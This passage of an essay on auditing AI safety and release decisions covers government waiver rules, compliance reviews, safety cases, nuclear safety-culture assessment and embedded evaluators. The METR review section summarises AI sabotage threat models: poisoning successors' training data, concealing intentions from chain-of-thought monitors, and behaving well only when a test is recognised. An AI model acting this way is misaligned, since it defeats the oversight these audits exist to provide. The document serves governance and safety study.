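A decision to set a rule aside should have its own record. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* shows two ways of handling such decisions. It covers systems that government departments use to make administrative decisions about clients, or assessments that feed into those decisions. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for meeting the requirements, unless the department's head names someone else. The original 2019 version also required departments to rate each system's impact from level I to level IV. A level III system needed approval from the department's top official, and a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

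Under an early draft checklist for the directive, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, departments had to publish the source code of their automated decision systems. A department that wanted to keep its code private had to get approval from a central review board and publish its reasons. Code for systems classified as secret was exempt automatically. When the board grants an exemption, an auditor can examine the request, the reason and a decision made by someone outside the programme. When the exemption is automatic, the auditor can check only whether the system was correctly classified.

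If a department skips a requirement without asking for an exception, people outside the department may not notice. In its fourth review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how each system meets the requirements and submit it before the system goes into use. An official who had approved the summary would find it harder to say later that nobody had noticed a missing safeguard.

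The United States has a more elaborate process for waivers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the current rules in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a required safeguard for a particular high-impact system after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that following the rule would increase risk overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days with the justification and evidence, and must recertify it every year. The agency then publishes a summary. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also makes information about waivers part of agencies' regular reporting on AI.

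Langevin considers the "impediment" test more permissive than the Biden administration's. But the 2024 memorandum had the same test in almost the same words, so Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* is right to describe the waiver process as carried over. Langevin's account of how agencies apply the test is more worrying. The Departments of Labor and Homeland Security have both published compliance plans. Labor expects to grant no waivers, and Homeland Security has not disclosed whether it has any.

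A low number of waivers might mean that agencies are complying with the safeguards, or that they have found easier ways around them. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the safeguards for high-impact systems or stop using them. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, some had met the requirements, a few seemed to have missed the deadline, and others had reclassified systems so that they no longer counted as high-impact and needed no waiver. Small pilot programmes are also largely exempt. An auditor who looks only at waivers will therefore see the most scrupulous officials and miss the rest, so the sample should include reclassified systems and long-running pilots.

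### Compliance reviews and criterion audits

Homewood and colleagues propose that outsiders check whether frontier AI companies follow their own safety frameworks, the documents in which developers state how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to outside reviews of their compliance. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this *compliance review* from an *adequacy review*, which examines whether the framework is good enough to manage the risk.

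The reviewer can measure compliance in three ways. The simplest is to grade each commitment as it stands. Another is to score how mature each process is, on a scale from improvised to fully optimised. The third is to turn each commitment into controls, which are specific practices the reviewer can mark as present or absent, and test a random selection of them. The paper gives five sample controls for keeping a model's safety case accurate after deployment. They include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release.

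In this example, a company could have both monitors in place and hold every meeting while its safety case was badly out of date, because none of the five controls involves checking whether the safety case is true. A reviewer would do better to compare several of its claims with recent incidents.

Vague commitments cause the opposite problem. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. No reviewer could find a breach of that statement. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such statements with conditions that would trigger a consultation.

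How much such a review could reveal depends on its design. In the least ambitious version, an accounting firm reads organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces that a review took place but does not hold any release until the result is known. Homewood and colleagues think a company could manage this on its first attempt. It might be useful practice, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it. In the more ambitious version, the reviewers also read procedural documents, interview staff and examine some specific controls, and the overall result is published. This is the minimum that would give a board or a regulator much useful information.

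*Criterion audits* require more definite answers. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by staff of the audit firm BABL AI, models them on financial audits. An independent auditor decides whether an algorithmic system meets a law or standard, using published criteria specific enough that each has a clear answer. After initial scoping, the organisation submits documents and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. The auditor then verifies the evidence, such as by examining communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. The audit ends with a public report on each criterion and a certificate of the result.

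BABL AI has used the method under a New York City law on hiring software. The law requires an audit to compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. To calculate it, someone has to choose what counts as selection. Suppose 30% of men and 24% of women get interviews, but 6% of men and 3% of women get jobs. The ratio is 0.80 for interviews, which just meets a common rule of thumb in US employment law, and 0.50 for jobs, which is well below it. Even this narrow audit involves reviewing a human judgement, because the auditor has to examine why the employer chose to count interviews or jobs.

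The BABL AI criteria also go beyond the law by covering governance. The organisation must have someone accountable for the risk of bias, define that person's duties and show that the person has carried them out. One sub-criterion requires that this person have influence over changes to the product, which is close to requiring a decision right. The framework describes its own weaknesses. A company may shop around for a lenient auditor, and the New York law requires the employer to have had an audit within the past year and published a summary, but doesn't require the tool to pass.

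A compliance review can show that a company kept its own promises, and a criterion audit can show that a system and the people responsible for it met an outside standard. Neither shows whether the promise or the standard was any good. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass a compliance review every year, much as GPT-4o passed its launch tests. Finding out whether a system was safe enough to deploy requires examining the reasoning behind the decision to deploy it.

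### Safety cases and METR's review of Anthropic

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It makes a main claim, such as that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Narrower claims support the main one, and each rests on evidence that a reviewer can inspect. Operators of oil platforms, railways and military aircraft have used safety cases for decades.

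Safety cases can go badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, which prepared the case, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. People throughout the project assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. A reviewer should look for claims that nobody involved seriously expected to fail.

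*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) is close to a safety case. It argued that the company's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It based its conclusion on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

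Anthropic asked METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the argument in its sabotage risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. From 20 August 2025, METR's staff had the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's alignment, and evidence Anthropic had used to judge the model's capacity for autonomous action. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities.

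METR had to take much of this on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models, which supported the claim that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. To test the checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR approach other staff privately, but by the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account matched the company's answers. One interview is weak evidence for a whole checklist, but the method is sound and other auditors should use it.

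Asking for details worked better. Anthropic had first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for more, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company had made a mistake about its own training, and nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone had lied.

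METR graded its disagreements by whether they threatened the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. After Anthropic's revisions, the review listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. One was that the model might have learned to pursue bad aims without writing them down, in which case monitoring its reasoning would reveal little. Another was that the model might recognise tests without reasoning about it, so its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR also found that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be to sabotage safety research or poison data under the company's actual precautions. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because the model was not very capable.

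That last reason limits how far the result applies to today's much stronger models. METR has kept reviewing them, with access to more information. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages redacted from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In its 2025 review, METR examined whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence. This was also not an audit of a release decision, because METR did not investigate who had approved the release of Opus 4, what they had read or whether anyone had objected. Anthropic had released the model in May, five months before the report came out. A company could write an excellent argument in October for a careless decision it made in May, so a governance auditor would want the version of the argument that existed on the day of the decision, if there was one.

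### How nuclear regulators assess safety culture

Auditors can learn little from records and arguments about whether people feel able to object. Nuclear regulators have tried to assess this since the Chernobyl accident in 1986, after which the International Atomic Energy Agency popularised the term *safety culture*. The term means, roughly, that an organisation and its people give safety problems the attention they deserve, ahead of competing goals.

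The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission strengthened its own checks in 2006, partly because of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission had regarded the plant as a good performer and had agreed to let it run several weeks past the date regulators first wanted for an inspection.

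When the commission's inspectors find a fault, they now also record whether a weakness in culture contributed, such as poor decision-making or reluctance to report problems. They follow up on weaknesses that recur. A plant with serious or repeated failures must commission an outside assessment of its safety culture, and the commission evaluates that assessment and does work of its own. Assessors survey the workforce, interview people at every level, run group discussions, and watch meetings and shift handovers, then look for disagreements between these sources. If 90% of staff say in the survey that they can raise concerns, but three groups independently describe the same engineer whose career stalled after doing so, the assessors have learned something they would have missed from the survey alone.

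The evidence that such assessments predict safety is fairly weak. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes, 2014) used a survey of more than 2,800 workers at 63 sites. Sites with better scores tended to do better on several measures of safety at the time, but the link with performance a year later was less clear. Major accidents are too rare for anyone to test whether a survey predicts them.

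In other industries, injuries may partly shape an organisation's safety climate (workers' shared view of how much safety matters there) as well as result from it. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) pooled earlier research and found that past injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt will naturally give their employer a low score.

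An AI auditor could use the same methods, but should not turn the results into a single score or a pass mark. Surveys and group discussions are most useful for finding people to interview and decisions to sample. Confidentiality may make people more candid. Nuclear plants review one another through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which keeps its findings confidential, although Homewood and colleagues note that a plant may disclose that a review took place.

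### A worked audit

Suppose a software company sells an assistant that answers telephone questions for pharmacies. Its safety team tests the assistant on 400 questions about children's medicines, finds six wrong doses, and asks for a six-week delay. On 5 March the operations chief overrules the team and approves a launch on 10 March. The one condition is that the assistant must transfer every question about a child's dose to a pharmacist. Company policy lets the operations chief overrule a safety objection after consulting the medical director.

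Some months later an auditor picks this decision because it involved an override. The decision record is better than most. It includes the three options considered, the safety team's objection in full, the condition and the operations chief's signature. It also gives an estimate of "under 1%" for the chance of serious harm to a customer within three months. The auditor also collects system logs, phone records and emails, and separately interviews each person involved.

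| Question | Evidence | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|---|
| Did the operations chief have the authority? | The policy and the signature | Yes, if the consultation took place |
| Did the objection reach the operations chief? | The document log shows the two-page summary opened at 16:40 and approval given at 16:52; nobody opened the full test report from that account | The summary arrived; no evidence that the chief read the full report |
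| Was there a consultation? | A four-minute call at 16:44; the chief remembers discussing children's doses, the medical director doesn't | A call took place; the company can't show that it covered the objection |
| Did the company meet the condition? | The system log shows transfers starting on 19 March | No, not for the first nine days |
| Did a sales deadline drive the decision? | An email of 4 March about a contract that depended on launching by 15 March | The chief had been told of the deadline; the reason remains unproven |
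| Was it wrong to launch? | All of the above | Not something this record can settle |

The missed condition is the firmest and most serious finding. During those nine days the assistant answered 2,300 questions about children's doses. The tests had found six errors in 400 trials. At that rate, about 35 of the answers would have been wrong, but with so few errors to estimate from, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 75. The auditor can report this without knowing whether any child was harmed. The condition was missed because the engineer building the transfers had never seen the approval and was working to a later date.

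The estimate of under 1% is harder to assess. If transfers had worked from the start, very few wrong answers would have reached customers, and the estimate might have been reasonable. With no transfers and 35 wrong doses, the risk would be below 1% only if each dose had less than about a 1 in 3,500 chance of causing serious harm. Nobody recorded the chance of harm per dose or explained where the estimate came from. The auditor can therefore report that the estimate had no recorded basis, but not that the operations chief should have known it was too low.

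The head of safety is certain that the contract was the reason for the decision, and the operations chief denies it. The email isn't enough to settle this, because someone can know about a deadline and still decide on other grounds. Examining more decisions might help. If the operations chief had overruled eight of nine objections when a contract was pending and two of ten when none was, the auditor could report the pattern. But the objections in the contract cases might have been weaker, so the auditor would need to read them before suggesting a motive.

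The record doesn't include facts needed to judge whether the launch was wrong, such as how often tired pharmacists give wrong doses over the phone and how many callers would otherwise have had no advice. The auditor can report that the company never compared the two and recommend that it do so next time.

The other recommendation is that the company's release software block a product launch while any condition is unmet. The company reports in May that it has made the change. In June the auditor creates a dummy release with an unmet condition and tries to launch it. The auditor then checks the four real releases since May to see whether anyone marked a condition as met without evidence.

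## Who does the reviewing, and what they may see and publish

The auditor in the imaginary pharmacy assistant case read emails and phone records, interviewed everyone involved and came back in June to test the repair. Very few outsiders have had that much freedom at a frontier AI developer. Internal auditors, auditors the company hires for a specific job, government officials or *embedded evaluators* could do such a review. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Reviewers with more access tend to face tighter limits on what they can publish.

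| Reviewer | Independence | Knowledge | Access | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Employees, but they report to the board | Know the company well; may lack AI expertise | The widest, at least in principle | Almost none; the board reads their reports |
| Hired outside auditors | The company usually chooses and pays them | Know how other firms work; must learn how this one does | Whatever the contract allows, often for a few weeks | Depends on the contract |
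| Embedded evaluators | The company lets them in and can end the arrangement | Know AI models well; learn about the company over months | Close to an employee's | At best, free to publish conclusions, with some evidence redacted |
| Government reviewers | Need no money from the company, but face political pressure | Varies widely | Voluntary, unless a law compels it | The government decides, and may keep findings secret |

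### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, who had also applied the three lines model to AI developers, argued for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Internal auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett also warned that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that an auditor who can't recognise a bad practice will be of little use.

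Gomez and colleagues, who credit Schuett as among the first to make this argument, worked out how a developer might set up such a function. Internal auditors would work at three levels. At the model level, they would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do, and whether its filters stop harmful output when someone is trying to get past them. These checks give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, need scarce specialists, and go out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new methods.

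At the system level, auditors check whether access controls, logging and incident response work in live use. Ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills, and the findings stay valid longer. But a system audit can only establish that staff would notice someone getting past the model's safeguards, not how often that happens.

Governance auditors rely mostly on interviews, documents and walking through procedures with staff. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and longest-lasting, but this is truer when the audit covers formal structures than when it covers behaviour. Reconstructing ten disputed releases from message threads costs more than reading a year of board minutes. Gomez and colleagues also note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 in 2025, and such growth can disrupt reporting lines well before the next yearly audit.

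The same authors warn that governance can look sound on paper while the actual controls fail. Their example is Equifax, a US credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left a known software flaw unpatched. In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the company.

The Equifax case also shows that an internal audit can find a weakness without getting it fixed. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that the company's own audit had found more than 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities in 2015, two years before the breach, and had described patching as running on an "honor system". The auditors had examined practice as well as policy, but Equifax didn't fix the weakness and never carried out a follow-up audit. Combining governance audits with system audits, as Gomez and colleagues recommend, would not have helped unless somebody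 could also make management act.

**Staffing.** A developer could employ all its internal auditors, outsource the work, or split it between employees and outside specialists. Employees know how the company works, can follow a problem over several years, and keep sensitive material within the company's own security systems. But people outside the company may dismiss their findings because the company is reviewing itself, and an auditor recruited from the safety team might have to audit controls they designed. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for such recruits.

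An outside firm can start quickly and knows how other companies run audits, but it may also want to sell consulting to its client, and the client has to send its most sensitive information outside the company. The paper recommends the shared arrangement, in which a chief audit executive employed by the developer would plan the work, report to the board, bring in specialists for particular audits, and restrict what each of them sees. Developers can start audits before they have built a whole department. Monzo, a British online bank, began with fully outsourced internal audit in 2018, moved to a shared arrangement, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

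**Frequency.** Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit could find a fault in the approval process three releases late. They would keep the yearly cycle for governance and add quarterly or half-yearly audits for the fastest-moving risks, particularly after a serious incident. Auditors could do an unscheduled review in six to eight weeks if, for example, a release went ahead without the required safety approval. Software could check logs continuously. All of these reviews also take up safety staff's time, which is a good reason not to do everything quarterly.

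**Access.** Professional standards entitle internal auditors to any information they need. At an AI developer, this could include the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, so the paper suggests measures such as secure rooms, different levels of access for different auditors, and time limits. OpenAI, for example, gave the evaluation group Apollo Research time-limited access to the written reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, and restricted how much Apollo could request. Auditors who can't see enough should say that they are offering only limited assurance.

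Someone reviewing a release decision rarely needs the model's weights. They need approval emails, incident records and frank interviews, which can be very embarrassing but won't help anyone build a weapon. The paper rates such material as medium to high in sensitivity because it can reveal how staff get around the rules, which is what a governance auditor is looking for. Boeing had documented procedures for building the 737 MAX, and only audits of actual practice revealed that workers weren't following them. A company therefore has a much weaker security case for withholding its decision records than for withholding its weights.

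### What an outside audit can assure

The public rarely sees an internal auditor's report, so Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine frontier developers as well. They want these audits to cover safety decision-making because risk comes from a combination of software, hardware and governance, and because a model can cause harm inside the company without reaching a customer.

Their four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit justifies, not the company itself, so an audit at a high level could still produce a damning report on the developer.

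| Level | What auditors do | What a reader can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The systems bear out the company's claims, provided that its information is right | Yes; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Get more confidential material, study decision records, interview staff and assess the whole company | The company's practices match its claims, with less resting on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
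| AAL-3 | Cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, taking fewer assumptions for granted | The findings hold for the whole company, though a determined deception could still succeed | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Verify enough to detect any deception that would change the findings | The company has not misled the auditors about anything important | Not yet |

AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors could say much about human decisions. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was closer to AAL-1, because it relied on a single staff interview and on computing figures METR couldn't verify. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 to be the baseline for frontier AI generally. They hope further research will make the top two levels possible, and for technical claims it may. An engineer might one day prove how much computing power a training run used, but it's hard to imagine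 proof that a chief executive never told a colleague to drop an objection.

Under the proposal, findings would also lapse automatically once their assumptions stop being true. An audit that assumed a limit of 500 customers would have lapsed on the day a sales manager raised the limit to 50,000. Companies could correct factual errors before publication but would have no say over the conclusions. The board would read the full report, and the public might get a redacted version.

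### The offers of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that asks every frontier AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic promised to give this access whether or not the other companies did. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

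These offers were generous by the industry's earlier standards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which the leading developers fund, had said that outside assessments could confirm a company's claims or supplement its expertise "where appropriate", which left the company to decide when they were appropriate. Evaluators had been asking for firmer terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of independent evaluation groups, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

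Amodei had named METR as a possible evaluator and compared the plan with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. An accountant might have to withdraw from an audit over ties like those METR itself had disclosed: some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees.

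Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The charge about independence is harder to sustain, because METR has published criticism of a company whose work it reviewed. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had assessed the danger of AI automating AI research. In the review, published in May 2026, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

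Dependence can still affect a report in less obvious ways, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits. METR needs good relations with the companies, and this influenced the design of the pilot assessment, which gave them a "silent exit option". METR also set a high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each choice is defensible on its own. But readers can't tell how much these choices together affected the report, and a reviewer with a legal right of entry would have had less reason to make them.

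### The dispute over publication

On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees observe the evaluators at work, and whether to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

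According to the Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control as late as 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all its work with evaluators. Evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, it said, but it kept the right to approve reports by new firms until they had learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

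The companies' fear is reasonable, because an evaluator may learn training methods that cost a fortune to develop, and a rival could profit from a single casual remark. METR (2026) therefore forbids its staff to comment on AI companies on the basis of confidential information. It even warns them about calendar entries, because event names appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. These rules can't stop hackers, however. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public AI models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a service that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it counted both incidents as near misses and has spent more on security since.

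A third person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, gave the main reply to the trade-secret argument. They told Reuters that the information someone needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

The proposed safeguards could also weaken the reviews. Employees are unlikely to say that a manager ignored a warning if an observer is in the room. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would protect secrets, but it would leave them with less to compare. Because there are few qualified evaluators, the ban could also make a small organisation dependent on a single developer. Requiring evaluators to wait before taking a job at a rival seems a better way to guard against leaks.

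### The METR agreement and its first results

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

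Anthropic can't veto publication under these terms. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal communications and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. This is a sensible compromise, and much better than the control the companies reportedly wanted at the start of October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

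The first results appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

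METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic's reason was that the material was confidential and might help rival developers move faster. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

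The redactions mattered much less when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages Anthropic had removed would have done the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. It also pointed out that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none. When the subject is how fast a company is improving its models, the best evidence of risk is also what its competitors would most like to know. This overlap, which Reuters' source described, probably explains the difference between the two cases.

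Readers of the November assessment must therefore trust METR about much that they once had to trust Anthropic about. That is still an improvement, because METR gains nothing from a reassuring answer and has shown that it will publish a less reassuring one. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A governance auditor would naturally ask next who at Anthropic had judged otherwise and whether any colleague had objected, and evaluators with laptops and desks in the building are well placed to find out.

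Deep access may also help change what a company does. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month, describes broader monitoring than METR's testers had first found.

More agreements should follow soon, because the White House accord calls for each signatory to have an external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's terms with METR would be a good model. The harder test will come when an evaluator wants to publish something that seriously damages the company, because Anthropic can still end its arrangement with METR.

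### Government reviewers

Government reviewers don't need a developer's money, but they need its consent unless a law requires it to cooperate. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. People in Britain feared that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The United States had a review framework by then, but the Trump administration wouldn't publish it, and organisations on the left and right wrote to ask for its release. A government can be independent of the company and still give the public less information than a redacted METR report would.

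Amodei's comparison with banking has the same limitation. Bank supervisors have deep access, but US law generally keeps their examination findings confidential. Those findings still matter because supervisors can order a bank to change. Embedded evaluators have no such power and depend on publicity, so control over publication matters much more at an AI company than at a bank.

### Who chooses and who pays

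A company that chooses its own reviewer can hire someone lenient and drop anyone who proves difficult. It doesn't have to threaten reviewers, because they know their next contract depends on the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

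Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but its other business with Anthropic is the bigger worry. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models. A harsh evaluation could hurt sales of a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt.

METR took no payment for its November assessment. It can afford to refuse payment, having reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it needs for much of its research, and it depends on the companies for access. Donations therefore remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but not the one METR described in its Frontier Risk Report.

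Financial auditing has long had trouble with these conflicts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which moved the choice of auditor from executives to a board committee. The act also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on each audit to rotate after five years, and created a body to inspect auditors. The audited company still pays the auditor. AI developers could copy the first two rules now by letting the board committee in the White House accord choose the evaluator and refusing any evaluator that also sells their products.

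**Outside appointment and pooled funding.** *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal to finance AI audits from a pooled industry fund, under the rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The best evidence for this idea comes from an experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Plants in the comparison group chose and paid their auditors as usual, and those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. In the second year they also paid for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely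 report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from outside appointment alone. A second inspector can also check a smokestack audit by taking another reading, but no similar measurement can show whether an executive gave an objection a fair hearing. I expect the benefit to be smaller for governance audits, though probably still worth having.

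Outside appointment also needs enough auditors to appoint. In England, a central body appoints the auditors of most local councils and sets the scale of fees. By the deadline for the 2022–23 accounts, auditors had finished only five of 467 audits, mainly because the profession was short of staff and had a backlog from earlier years. A fund for AI audits could soon run into the same problem, since few people have the skills and many of them have worked for the developers or have friends there.

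**Rotation.** Changing auditors regularly stops them from becoming too close to a client, but each new auditor has to learn the business again. Italy has made listed companies change their audit firm periodically since the 1970s. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), by Mara Cameran and colleagues, found that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than later. Three years is a very long time at an AI company, so it would make more sense to rotate individual evaluators and keep the organisation in place, as the American rule for lead partners does.

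**Accreditation.** Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the inspection body that Congress created in 2002. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry.

There is decent evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work. Some countries refused to let the American inspectors examine local firms that audited companies listed in the United States, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who might face an inspection with auditors who wouldn't. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) found that auditors who might be inspected warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls.

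Licensing would achieve much less without inspections, as Arthur Andersen's accountants were all licensed. An AI scheme would also have to define competent work in a young field. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. Governance audits could probably start sooner than technical ones, because an inspector can already check whether an auditor interviewed the people who objected, obtained the original decision record and went back to see whether the company had fixed the fault.

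## Checking the people who supervise AI outputs

A frontier developer makes perhaps a few dozen release decisions a year, while a hospital, bank or welfare office may make thousands of AI-assisted decisions a week. These organisations usually rely on human overseers to catch wrong outputs. They can show an auditor the overseers' names, training certificates and signatures without knowing how many of the AI's mistakes the overseers catch.

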